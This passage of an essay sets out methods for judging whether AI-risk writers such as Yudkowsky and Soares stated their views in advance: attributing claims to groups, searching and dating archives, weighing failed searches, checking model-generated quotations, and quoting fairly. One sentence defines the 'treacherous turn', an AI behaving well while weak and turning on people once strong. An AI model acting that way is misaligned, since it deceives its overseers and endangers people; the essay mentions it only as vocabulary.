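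Barnett and colleagues charge that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make them friendly, and then either reinterpreted their old claims or relied on their vagueness. The essay quotes the 2025 book and its online supplement at some length, but nothing that either man wrote before the end of 2019. To show either reinterpretation or vagueness, a critic has to produce the original claim, and then either compare it with the later reading or explain what it failed to rule out. The charge may be correct, but the essay does not establish it even for the two people it names.

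One defender in the forum discussion wrote that many arguments about AI risk are necessarily logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. This reasonably answers the complaint that the book lacks evidence, but it doesn't address what anybody predicted. Another defender said that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated the demand for purely empirical evidence, and linked to a page of LessWrong's wiki as support. A wiki page is poor evidence of what one man thought at a particular time.

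The most relevant reply came from a commenter who found the general argument for AI doom fairly convincing but thought the book had presented it badly. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares are the argument's most prominent proponents, but that not everyone agrees with their presentation and critics could have consulted several texts to find the best version. The commenter's example was the claim that AI systems will have alien preferences. Barnett and colleagues dispute this by arguing that the failures the book cites, such as a chatbot praising Hitler or flattering its users, are recognisably human. But as the commenter remembered Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the danger comes from a superintelligence that optimises for anything short of the full range of human preferences. Its goals would not have to be alien, and a superintelligent human with selfish goals might be just as dangerous.

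If this is accurate, Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion depends on the premise of alien preferences, but not everyone who reaches a similar conclusion needs that premise. The essay's defender accepted this, agreeing that no single text or pair of people fully represents the community and that refuting Yudkowsky and Soares does not refute everyone else. But the defender added that someone who drops the premise has a different argument and should say so. The commenter had described reading the book with friends, finding flaws in it and working out how to fix them. The defender said this was developing a new view, which Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject.

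I think the defender is right about the history.

A repaired argument may be the best one to assess when deciding whether AI is dangerous, but it is not evidence of what anyone believed before the repair.

Some findings about Yudkowsky and Soares also apply to other people in the field. Many entered it through Yudkowsky's writing, and anyone who took a premise from him also took on any flaws in it. They cannot dismiss him as an eccentric when a critic attacks that premise and still rely on it elsewhere. But the charge that Yudkowsky and Soares always declare their theories compatible with new evidence is about how two people behave, and others have behaved differently. Christiano acknowledged failed predictions in 2023, as did Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI. A critic who wants to extend the charge to the field, or even to MIRI, would therefore need examples from other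 people.

### When the group changes and its members do not

Ngo's post shows how easily a writer can shift from one unit to another. In the original version, he named Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the founders of the field, then gave much the same warning as Garfinkel about justification drift, addressed to people whose reasons change while their conclusions "remain the same". A commenter who had taken part since the early days objected that many of the supposedly newer arguments had appeared in early discussions, but were written up less clearly or emphasised less. He thought the warning was unfair if Ngo meant it for Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others of that period.

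Ngo apologised and changed "your conclusions" to the conclusions "of a field". This made the claim easier to defend, but he was no longer accusing anyone in particular. He also listed the shifts he had in mind, such as researchers becoming more concerned about whether a trained system would hold the goal they intended and less concerned about AI that improves itself. He offered three explanations, which could all be partly true: newcomers had joined because of the original arguments and then disagreed with them, some of the original proponents had changed their minds, or readers had misunderstood the proponents and only the emphasis had changed. Ngo said he would be surprised if any one of these explained most of the shifts.

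The first explanation is a composition effect, in which a group's average opinion moves because its membership does. Suppose ten people write about AI risk and eight of them rely on a certain premise. Thirty more people then join, of whom six rely on it. The share relying on the premise has fallen from 80 per cent to 35 per cent (14 of 40) without anyone changing their mind, but an observer who compared the two figures might conclude that the community had abandoned the premise.

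The share who accept the premise can also stay the same while people change their minds. If half of the original eight supporters give it up and 28 of the thirty newcomers accept it, the share is still 80 per cent.

| Invented case | Original ten who rely on the premise | Thirty newcomers who rely on it | Share of all forty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their mind | 8 | 6 | 35% |
| Four of the original writers drop the premise | 4 | 28 | 80% |

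If w is the fraction of present writers who were also writing before, s is the share of them who rely on the premise now, and j is the share of newcomers who do, then the overall share is w × s + (1 − w) × j. In the first case this is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.35. Only a change in s is evidence that the original writers revised their views, and s can't be calculated from the overall share alone.

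Counting texts instead of people can distort the result further. If each of the original ten writes one essay and each newcomer writes three, people who rely on the premise write 26 of the 100 essays. The share appears to have fallen to 26 per cent, again without anybody changing their mind.

The reader of Adamczewski's summary who suggested that the community might have widened was describing a composition effect, in which a group's arguments change because its membership does. Adamczewski had written that members of the community made "several quite different arguments", which describes the group accurately but does not show whether any member moved from one argument to another. Finding out would require listing the people who were writing before a given date and tracking the arguments each of them made afterwards.

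*From paperclips to bombs* measured how posts about AI risk and alignment on the forum LessWrong changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It used a computer program to classify 884 posts from the year before and the year after the release, comparing each with 32 sample sentences about abstract dangers, such as nanobots turning the Earth into paperclips, and 32 about tangible ones, such as users tricking ChatGPT into producing harmful content. The posts shifted towards tangible risks by a statistically significant amount after ChatGPT appeared, and shifted again, though less, after GPT-4. Most people who posted discussed both kinds of risk, so the study concludes that the forum had not split into camps.

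The study is good evidence of what LessWrong discussed, but much weaker evidence that anybody revised an argument. Somebody who wrote about malware in 2023 may have kept every premise they held in 2021. Telling whether people revised their arguments or new people joined the discussion would require comparing earlier and later posts by the same people, and few people may have posted in both periods. The original collection contained 901 posts by 454 people, just under two each over two years, so many of them probably posted only once.

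Interviews can get closer to what individuals believe. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked people which research would most reduce existential risk and what mistakes the AI safety community had made, and encouraged them to give their own opinions without deferring to others. The report rightly presents the answers as their views at the time. But the questions changed gradually over the series, and the first interview took place more than three years after the 2019 cut-off. Interviewing the same people again with a fixed set of questions could at least reveal changes from 2023 onwards.

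If a shift in a field's views is a composition effect, the original members didn't revise their views, but the shift may still count against their arguments. Ngo thought that if newcomers arrived because of the original arguments and then rejected them, this was weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Another commenter replied that some such disagreement would occur even in an important field, so only an unusual amount should count. Ngo answered that he had found more shifts than he expected, so he had become slightly less confident. His reasoning holds for someone who started with his expectations, though how much to adjust depends on why the newcomers disagreed.

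The effect also makes "we" unreliable. A researcher who joined in 2021 and never relied on a sudden jump in capability can truthfully say "I never needed that premise". But "we never needed it" also covers people who were writing in 2008, and only their texts can support that claim.

### Doctrines and lineages

Historians of ideas have faced similar problems for much longer. In a 1969 article, Skinner criticised several of his colleagues' habits, two of which are common in arguments about AI risk.

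One mistake is to build a doctrine out of scattered remarks. Skinner's examples include Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who made some fairly conventional remarks about the different roles of a ruler and a law-making people. Later scholars credited him with a doctrine of the separation of powers, which others worked out long after his death. Skinner was scathing about historians who search old books for "anticipations" of later doctrines and grade each author on foresight.

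This objection is awkward for any attempt to decide whether a view was anticipated. The best answer is that the people in this dispute raised the question themselves. When an author says "I held this view all along", a reader has to look for the view in the earlier texts, and refusing to look would be as wrong as finding it everywhere. Skinner's warning still limits what the reader may conclude. A remark about machine goals in an email from 2001, a blog comment by somebody else in 2008 and a paragraph of Bostrom's from 2014 do not show that "the community" believed something, unless there is evidence that people at the time connected them. Citations would help, as would a text in which one person combined the ideas.

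Skinner also criticized historians who assume that a great writer must have had a consistent system. When two passages conflict, they look for a deeper reading that reconciles them, though the writer may simply have been inconsistent or changed his mind. The temptation to do this is greater with a group, whose members had no obligation to agree. Barnett's 2023 post treated three MIRI authors together, and a reader who does this should expect some contradictions among them and not try to reconcile them. A critic should not present a contradiction between two colleagues as one person's change of mind. Nor should a defender explain away a careless sentence by citing a more careful one that a colleague wrote.

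Skinner was mainly concerned with later readers who find concepts in a text that its author did not have. This mistake is less likely when the text is twenty years old than when it is six hundred, but terms such as "alignment" have changed meaning even in that time.

Skinner makes it harder to say what a group believed, but the philosopher of biology David Hull offers a way to identify the group without settling that question. In *Darwinism as a Historical Entity* (1985), he proposed treating a scientific school as biologists treat a species. An animal belongs to a species because of its ancestry, even if it lacks some feature that most of the others have. Hull argued that someone is likewise a Darwinian because of their place in a network of people who learned from, worked with and defended one another, and that no set of propositions defines the school.

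The history of Darwinism makes this plausible. Thomas Huxley was Darwin's most famous public defender, but he doubted that evolution always proceeded by small steps and never fully committed to natural selection. Asa Gray, Darwin's main ally in America, thought that God might guide the variations on which selection acts. A list of doctrines strict enough to define Darwinism would exclude one or both of them. Patrick Matthew had published the movement's central idea, natural selection, in 1831 in a book about timber for warships, but hardly anybody noticed and he had no part in the movement.

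On this approach, the AI risk community can replace most of its premises and remain the same community, just as a species can evolve. Newcomers who joined because of Yudkowsky's arguments and then rejected them are still his intellectual descendants. Hull's proposal also offers a way to test the suggestion that the community had widened. People who feared misuse of AI in 2010 were already members only if they were reading, citing and arguing with the others, which a reader can look up. If they were not, their early writings do not show that the community had thought of misuse in 2010.

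Hull also used the idea of the type specimen, the preserved individual to which biologists attach a species' name. It settles which species the name refers to, but it may be quite unusual for that species. The 2025 book could play the same role. Barnett and colleagues can reasonably use it to identify the tradition they are criticising, but it doesn't follow that other members of the tradition share its premises.

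Hull's approach makes change too easy to excuse here. If only ancestry matters, a defender can describe any replacement of premises as healthy evolution. But a lineage that has evolved differs from what it was, so a defender who appeals to Hull this way gives up the claim that the community held the present view all along. Hull's proposal allows a reader to say that a tradition relied on one premise in 2010 and another in 2020. It can't show whether the change was an improvement, which depends on the arguments.

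### Rules for attributing a claim to a group

Anyone who still wants to say what a group believed should follow a few rules.

1. **Put the unit and the dates in the verdict.** "Yudkowsky stated this in 2004" and "MIRI's published agendas up to 2019 are compatible with this" are both usable forms of words. "They always said this" is not.

2. **Decide who belongs before reading what they thought.** The test should not depend on opinions. It could be employment at an institute, a signature on a document, or a minimum number of posts on a forum before the cut-off date. Otherwise a defender can expel anyone whose old posts are embarrassing, and a critic can recruit a stranger whose posts are worse.

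3. **Match the evidence to the charge.** If a critic accuses Soares, an old essay by Yudkowsky does not clear him unless Soares endorsed it at the time. If the critic accuses the whole community, one early comment by a little-known member shows that somebody had the idea, but not that it was common.

4. **Give counts, and count silence separately.** Suppose that five of ten writers assert a premise, one denies it and four never mention it. The share who accepted it lies somewhere between 50 and 90 per cent, and the honest course is to report that range. An organisation's official statement can stand in for a count, but only as evidence of the organisation's position.

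5. **Report original members and newcomers separately.** If too few of the original members kept writing for a comparison, the verdict should be that the group's arguments changed and that nobody knows whether its members did.

6. **Accuse only individuals of bad faith.** A community can end up with a misleading account of its own past even though each member describes their own views accurately. To show that someone concealed a revision, a critic needs that person's earlier text, that person's later text, and some reason to think they remembered the first when they wrote the second.

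## Finding and dating what was written

After deciding whose claim to check, the reader needs to find what that person or group wrote before the cut-off date and confirm that the wording dates from then. To do this, the reader lists every place where the person or group published, finds archived copies, records the date of the version read, searches for the idea in the vocabulary of the time, and keeps a log that includes searches that found nothing.

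Searching the web for a phrase is a poor substitute for the list. It mostly turns up pages that people still link to, and those are likely to contain the passages that critics and defenders already quote to each other.

### Where to look

For Yudkowsky, the list would include the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists, his own website, Overcoming Bias, LessWrong, MIRI's papers and blog, Arbital, talks and interviews, social media, and any messages his correspondents kept. Noting the years he used each one makes it easier to see which years have no source.

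Ready-made collections can save some of this work. The *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, maintained by volunteers, contains 14,271 documents from sources including Arbital, MIRI's website, Yudkowsky's own site, research papers and several YouTube channels. It has a publication date for each document and a field for the date of later changes. However, it takes only "selected posts" from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Its listed sources include no mailing lists or social media, so a search of this collection alone would miss Yudkowsky's emails to the Extropians.

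An older copy is useful because nobody has updated it. Version 1.0 of the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022) dates from 4 June 2022, almost six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If a passage appears in that copy, its author did not add it in response to ChatGPT but could have added it in response to GPT-3.

In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) report that the first version of their collection showed the number of alignment preprints falling after 2020. They were suspicious, and found that they had started from bibliographies compiled in 2020 or earlier. After they trained a program to recognise alignment papers and ran it on a large preprint server, the data showed a rapid rise instead. Someone who had used the first version to argue that researchers stopped writing about a topic in 2021 would have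 mistaken a gap in the bibliographies for a change in the research.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a newer database, which starts just after the 2019 cut-off and so could help only with later arguments.

### Mailing lists

The earliest texts are the hardest to search and perhaps the easiest to underrate. *A double feature on the Extropians* describes its writer's surprise, on reading through the old forum, at how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk members had already covered in 1996. A search that began with LessWrong in 2009 would miss those earlier discussions.

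*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* announced a website for browsing about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. The site's maker later added the successor list, bringing the total to 256,000 messages over 20 years, with a gap of about a year and a half between the two archives. Most links in the old messages no longer work, so the site helps readers find archived copies. It also tidies up quoted text to make threads easier to read, but readers should check the raw message before deciding who wrote a particular line.

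The first years are missing from the public archive. In August 1996 Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, told the list that its first five years had no archive and that the current one had begun a couple of weeks earlier. According to a subscriber's message from the same period, *History/archive of list*, the organisers had treated the early list as "private". When Yudkowsky learned in 1999 that those years were apparently lost, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More told him to relax, saying that he himself had practically everything since 1991 or 1992 and believed at least a couple of others did too.

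So the early messages may well survive, but a search of the public archive doesn't cover them. This matters less for Yudkowsky, who was about 16 when the public archive began, than for older members of the list. Some of the older members' published writing is available elsewhere. A LessWrong user, Deku-shrub, has pieced together most of the early issues of the Extropians' magazine, *Extropy*, from 1988 to 1996, after the institute's website became slow and broken.

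Correspondents may also have copies. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard kept on his website a message he sent to SL4 in June 2006, which quotes Yudkowsky's side of an argument about training AI by reinforcement. Hibbard also sent it to three other lists, so the quoted lines would probably survive even if SL4's archive disappeared. A reply like this is good evidence for the lines it quotes, but Hibbard may have cut the text around them.

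Dates in these archives also need checking. The index page *Extropians*, for the folder of August 2000, lists 1,633 messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036. An email's date normally comes from the sender's computer, and some of those clocks were evidently wrong. A reader can usually correct such a date from the thread, since a reply must come after the message it answers. Readers can also easily mistake the date at the bottom of each archived page for the date of the message, when it is the date on which software generated the archive. On More's message of August 1996, that date is 1 November 2002.

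### Which version

The date on a blog post is usually when it was first published, but the author may have written the current text later. *New versions of posts in Map and Territory* explains that when MIRI published new editions of two books made from Yudkowsky's old posts, LessWrong replaced the posts with the revised text. The site added an icon that opens earlier versions, and began marking comments that readers had made on an older version. Someone who quotes one of these posts under its original date without checking the old version may be quoting a sentence that Yudkowsky wrote years later.

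Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 post *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* now begins with a paragraph, signed and dated May 2024, about what the post does and does not argue. That paragraph is evidence of what he said in 2024. Many edits are undated, so the rest of the post is evidence of what he said in 2007 only if an old copy has the same wording.

The revision history of an ordinary LessWrong post may take some effort to get. In an undated reply, *How to see the last update date of a post*, the site's staff explained that administrators could mark a new version as a "major revision", which made the history visible on the post's page. For other posts, readers had to retrieve the history through the site's API or ask the staff. The site may have made this easier since, so it is worth checking.

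The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, provides evidence that does not depend on the site's owner. Each saved copy has the date of capture in its address. One copy of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky dates from 22 October 2016. It proves that the text existed by then, which is enough for a cut-off at the end of 2019, although it doesn't prove that MIRI published the book in 2013.

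Two saved copies can also give the earliest and latest possible dates for a change. Suppose a sentence is missing from a copy saved in March 2018 and present in one saved in June 2021. The author added it between those dates, but these copies cannot show whether that was before the end of 2019. Unless another copy turns up, the reader should treat the sentence as undated.

Wiki pages change more often, though most keep a log of edits. The log for the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer* page shows that editors renamed it from "Paperclip maximizer" and credited the idea to different origins at different times. The page is therefore useful only as a lead for anyone looking for the first paperclip message.

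Arbital's pages now exist in several places, and some of those on LessWrong still show their old dates. *Arbital as single conversational locus* (alexei and Eric B, 2016), for example, is marked as last updated on 20 December 2016. A reader can compare the wording with independent mirrors of Arbital. Some pages also have "lenses", tabs that present the same subject in different ways and may have different authors. Users can now write new lenses (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*), so a reader should check the author and date of the tab as well as the page.

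For each passage, the reader should record when the author first published the text, the date of the quoted version, and the date they opened it. Saving a copy is also wise, since the page may change again.

### Talks, social media and private records

A recording of a talk is better evidence than a transcript, because an editor may have tidied up the speaker's words. If only the transcript survives, the reader should note its publication date as well as the date of the talk.

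Social media posts are easy to delete and hard to search. Since late 2010, the number in a Twitter post's address has encoded the time of posting, so a reader can date a deleted post from a surviving link but needs an archived copy to read its text. A screenshot alone is weak evidence because anyone can alter one.

Some reasoning never became public, or did so only later. Kirchner and colleagues warn that some important topics may have no documentation, because researchers thought the information too dangerous to share. Others came up only in conversations that nobody recorded. When an author produces an old private document in their own defence, the best confirmation is a copy from someone who received it at the time, preferably someone with no stake in the dispute.

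### Searching for ideas and keeping a log

Vocabulary changes, so searching for a present-day term may miss older texts that contain the idea. Arbital has a page on the "context disaster", in which a system behaves well in one setting, such as training, but not in another. The LessWrong team notes that people would now call this "misgeneralization". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses "treacherous turn" for a narrower idea, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. "Inner alignment" came into use only around 2019, so we can't infer anything about a writer's views from its absence in a 2008 essay.

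A reader can start with a few texts from the period, note the words they use for the idea, search for those words, and collect more from the results. The reader can stop when new words no longer turn up new passages. The search should also include words that someone who rejected the idea would have used, or it will find only supporting passages.

The log should be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the search. These invented entries come from a search for early warnings that an AI might behave well only until it was strong:

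| Place and period | Copy used | Search terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailing list, 1998–2002 | Public archive | "pretend", "trust", "strong enough" | 41 messages opened, nothing relevant |
| Blog, 2006–2009 | Captures from 2010 | The same, plus "treacherous" and "context" | Two passages saved |
| Second mailing list, 2003–2006 | None available | None | Not searched |

The first and last entries both produced no passages, but only the first is evidence that the writer said nothing on the subject. Recording only the two hits would lose that distinction.

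### What a failed search shows

How much a failed search shows depends on s, the chance that a writer who held the view left a surviving passage expressing it, and on the search coverage c, the share of the surviving relevant texts that the reader has examined. Let p be the reader's confidence before the search that the writer held the view.

If the writer held the view, the chance of finding a passage is sc, so the chance of finding nothing is 1 − sc. If the writer did not hold it, we assume the search will find nothing. By Bayes's rule, confidence after a failed search should be p(1 − sc) / [p(1 − sc) + (1 − p)].

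Suppose the reader starts out 50 per cent confident that someone held the view, and s is 80 per cent. If the search covers 60 per cent of the texts, the chance of missing the view in someone who held it is 1 − (0.8 × 0.6), or 52 per cent. Finding nothing then lowers the reader's confidence to 0.26/0.76, or about 34 per cent. If the search covers 95 per cent of the texts, finding nothing lowers it to about 19 per cent.

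| Search coverage | Chance that the writer held the view | Chance that a passage exists but the search missed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 34% | 21% |
| 95% | 19% | 3% |
| 100% | 17% | 0% |

The last column matters more for a verdict of "stated in advance", which requires a document. At 95 per cent coverage, a critic can be fairly confident that no surviving text states the view, but the chance that the writer believed it is still almost one in five. Even a complete search cannot reduce that chance to zero, because some people never write down what they think, and others lose what they wrote.

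These figures assume, among other simplifications, that a writer who held the view left at most one passage. If they left three, scattered independently through the texts, a search covering 60 per cent would miss all three only 6.4 per cent of the time, and finding nothing would lower confidence to about 20 per cent instead of 34. A claim to have argued a point constantly is therefore much easier to check than a claim to have mentioned it once.

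The calculation also assumes that the passage is equally likely to be in any of the texts. But people may have shared speculative ideas in private emails and left them out of published papers. If the reader has examined 60 per cent of the texts but there is only a 20 per cent chance that the passage is among them, a failed search lowers confidence only to about 46 per cent. Reporting high coverage after reading every paper but none of the emails would be a mistake.

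The 80 per cent is a guess, and so is the coverage unless someone has a complete list of what survives. Max More's private copy of the early Extropians messages would count as surviving text even though the public cannot search it. A careful reader would give a range and check whether the verdict changes from one end to the other.

### Searching with language models

Language models make much of this work faster. They can suggest older words for a modern idea and search thousands of messages for passages that express the idea in unexpected words. The maker of the Extropians website used a related technique, converting each message into a list of numbers so that messages on similar subjects appear close together on a map.

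In *How prescient was the early AI safety community?* (2026), a participant in early discussions describes asking Anthropic's Claude to judge how well four early texts had held up, including a record of a 2013 conversation between him, Yudkowsky and three others. He said he had not vetted the results. Such assessments are a reasonable way to decide what to read first, but a person should check the passages before basing a verdict on them.

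Models generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, so they can invent a quotation that sounds like Yudkowsky but that he never wrote. Giving the model the right page makes this less likely, but the model may still paraphrase the page and put quotation marks around the result. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that one existing system often did this. The paper proposes forcing the model, once it opens a quotation, to copy a continuous stretch of the source. With this method, between 98.1 and 100 per cent of quotations matched the source exactly.

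Twenty-two public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). According to the full report by the BBC and EBU, 12 per cent of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations had significant errors in those quotations. Perplexity rewrote a union leader's words and presented them as a key quote. ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's remark to President Zelensky, although the source it cited named the right person. Misattribution seems especially likely with mailing lists, where one email often contains the words of several people.

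The assistants also confused dates. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 BBC article. A model reading old forum posts could make a similar mistake by treating the date a post was imported or later edited as the date it was written.

The broadcasters tested free versions from May and June 2025, and the best models have since become much better at copying accurately. In a test of quotations supporting medical claims, *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) found that 100 per cent of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed a check for exact wording, compared with 69 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But an exact quotation can still mislead if the words belong to someone the author was answering, or come from a paragraph added in 2024.

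Models also cite pages that don't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses cited by ten models and agents. Between 3 and 13 per cent of the addresses failed to open and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, so they had probably never existed. The two "deep research" agents, which run many searches to write a long report, had a combined rate of 10.7 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent for the simpler search tools. When the researchers gave three models a program to check addresses, the share of dead links fell below 1 per cent.

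This program would be useful for searching old texts, but the Wayback Machine never saved some real pages, so a missing capture does not prove that a model made up an address, such as that of a small website from 1999. A working address also does not show that the quotation is on the page.

Invented references have also entered published research, so a citation in a paper does not prove that the cited essay exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references and compared the share they could not match with the share before language models were common. From the excess, they estimated that papers in four large collections contained 146,932 invented citations in 2025. Most of the affected papers had only a few, scattered among real references. In the preprints the team followed to journal publication, 85.3 per cent of the invented references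 remained in the published versions. The problem has grown quickly. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study that found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

People were careless with references before language models, too. *GhostCite* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that researchers copied a substantial fraction of their citations from other papers without consulting the originals. The reader should therefore check every quotation in the source, whether it came from a model, a critic or a footnote. That means finding the exact words, checking who wrote them and in which version, and reading the surrounding text. If the words are not there, the quotation should not count as evidence, however plausible it sounds.

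Opening every hit doesn't reveal the passages a model missed. When a model returns nothing, the log should list the texts it processed, and the reader should test the model on passages already known to be in the archive. If it finds 15 out of 20 and does equally well on unknown passages, a search covering 95 per cent of the texts effectively covers only about 71 per cent. In the earlier example, finding nothing would then lower confidence to about 30 per cent, not 19.

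## Choosing quotations fairly and having the reading checked

A quotation can match its source exactly and still mislead. Critics have accused climate scientists of agreeing in the 1970s that an ice age was coming and later switching to warnings about heat, a charge much like the one against the AI risk case. When Peterson and colleagues presented their research on this charge at a conference, they noted that sceptics use the supposed reversal to dismiss current work on global warming. Their full article, *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008), showed that scientists had never agreed that an ice age was coming, even though most of the sentences quoted as evidence were real.

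### How an accurate quotation misleads

The simplest way to quote unfairly is to take a sentence out of context. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report by the National Science Board as saying that the present warm period "should be drawing to an end", leading into the next glacial age. Senator James Inhofe repeated the quotation in the Senate. Schlesinger's wording was accurate except for "into" where the report had "to", but the report placed that glacial age about 20,000 years in the future. In the sentence after the quoted one, the board wrote that it was possible, "or even likely", that human interference had already put the climate on a different path. It went on to mention warming from carbon dioxide as well as cooling from dust.

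Douglas Walton and Fabrizio Macagno, who study argumentation, treat quoting out of context as a way of manipulating commitments, because it makes people appear committed to something they are not. To avoid this, the reader should reproduce the whole paragraph and read at least the paragraphs on either side. For a talk, the reader should also record where in the talk the passage came, which was later disputed for a quotation from Soares.

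A passage quoted with its full context can still come from an unrepresentative text. Inhofe took much of his evidence from the press, above all from a 1975 *Newsweek* article called "The Cooling World". The article named four scientists, none of whom offered a projection. That same year the *New York Times* published one headline saying that major cooling might be ahead and another reporting a warming trend. Such articles are good evidence of what the public was hearing, but not of what scientists thought. Similarly, Soares's enchanted broom example shows how someone at MIRI explained the problem to an audience. A critic who wants to know what MIRI's researchers were working on would do better to read their technical papers, though a defender still cannot deny that the broom example was used.

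Another way to choose quotations unfairly is to quote a weak spokesman. In a 2006 article, "Two Forms of the Straw Man", the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin described a fault subtler than the ordinary straw man, which distorts an opponent's argument. In this second form, now often called the "weak man", the critic reports an argument correctly, but picks one of the weakest on the other side and treats refuting it as refuting everyone on that side. Lowell Ponte's 1976 book *The Cooling* could easily be used this way. It predicted that cooling could lead to billions of deaths by 2050, but the climatologist Reid Bryson wrote in its preface that there were very few pages he could accept without questions about accuracy, precision or balance.

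Aikin and John Casey later added the "hollow man", an opponent the critic makes up, often introduced with words like "some people say". Defenders have their own version of the weak man, in which they quote their most careful colleague as though everyone had been that careful.

Finally, a reader may give an old word a meaning its author did not intend. In 1973 *Science Digest* warned that the end of the present warm period was due "soon", and then explained that on a geological time scale this could mean anything from two centuries to 2,000 years. Writers on AI seldom add such explanations. The remark that Yudkowsky praised in 2010, which compared controlling Earth's destiny with "understanding a sentence in English", looks badly mistaken if a machine understands a sentence whenever it can answer sensibly, but less so if understanding requires everything that a person brings to the sentence.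 A defender who prefers the more demanding meaning should find a text from around 2010 in which Yudkowsky, or someone he was talking to, used the word that way, to avoid choosing that meaning just because it makes the remark look right.

Errors of this kind are common even where nobody has much reason to mislead. In 2015 Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge pooled 28 studies that had checked claims in medical journals against the references cited for them. About 25 per cent of the claims contained some error, and about 12 per cent a serious one. In their larger 2025 review, of 46 studies and about 32,000 references, the rates were 17 and 8 per cent, with no clear improvement in recent years. At the 2025 rates, a critical essay with 20 citations would contain three or four errors, one or two of them serious. If the errors were independent, the chance that none of the 20 citations had a serious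 error would be about 19 per cent.

Those studies are a rough guide for the AI risk dispute. Most of the claims they checked were paraphrases, which are easier to get wrong than verbatim quotations. But the writers were usually citing background facts and did not need their sources to be wrong, whereas a critic of the AI risk case often does.

### A list of failed predictions

In June 2022, soon after Yudkowsky wrote that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel agreed that the risk deserved serious attention, but argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of anyone else who was smart and had thought about the subject for a long time. To support this, he used old passages by Yudkowsky to give six examples of what he saw as overconfidence.

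He considered two of them fairly clear. In an essay last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought it would probably lead to human extinction unless superintelligence came first. In 2001, Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel called three other examples more disputable. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers with little computing power building an AI that would improve itself and abruptly transform the world. He treated his early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive, although Garfinkel thought they had important gaps. In the 2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave from theorems about rational choice. Garfinkel's remaining example was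 that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account, as far as Garfinkel knew.

These examples differ in kind. Only the forecasts from 1999 and 2001 gave dates that had passed by the time Garfinkel wrote. Whether Yudkowsky overrated his own arguments depends on whether the objections to them are sound. Showing that he never acknowledged his mistakes would require reading most of what he has published.

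Garfinkel called the examples in his list "cherry-picked" in their heading, and said that a more comprehensive review would surely give a better impression. He admitted that he had either not fully read some of the texts or not read them for more than a year, and he put the chance that he would eventually want to correct something at about 50 per cent. In a footnote he said that picking out someone's failures is normally bad, even when the writer admits to doing it, but he hoped it was fair when the person was already highly respected and often pointed to their own successes.

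Richard Ngo objected strongly to the method. He thought that if nobody could write a similar post about another researcher, it was almost always because that researcher had never made any big claims. He called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone breaking new ground, and feared that judging people this way would favour those who are quiet and say fewer useful things. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but advised allowing for that and still taking the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more seriously than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without their probabilities deserving unusual weight.

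They were partly discussing different things, but Ngo was right about the arithmetic. An error rate is the number of misses divided by the number of predictions that have come true or failed. A list of misses gives at most the numerator. Suppose one writer makes 100 predictions and gets 20 wrong, while another makes four and gets two wrong. A hostile reader could list 20 failures by the first writer and only two by the second, although the first was wrong 20 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. The list of 20 would be the same if the first writer had made only 25 predictions.

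The list still disproves any claim that Yudkowsky has never made a dramatic and mistaken forecast about technology, and it made newer readers aware of texts that few of them had seen. It supports a claim about his general tendencies only if similar lists would be harder to compile for comparable people. Garfinkel later acknowledged that someone might be able to compile such a list for any public intellectual. He doubted that this applied to the nanotechnology example, since few people of about 20 decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone and found an organisation in response. That is a fair point about one example, but it does not show how the whole list compares with what could be compiled for other people.

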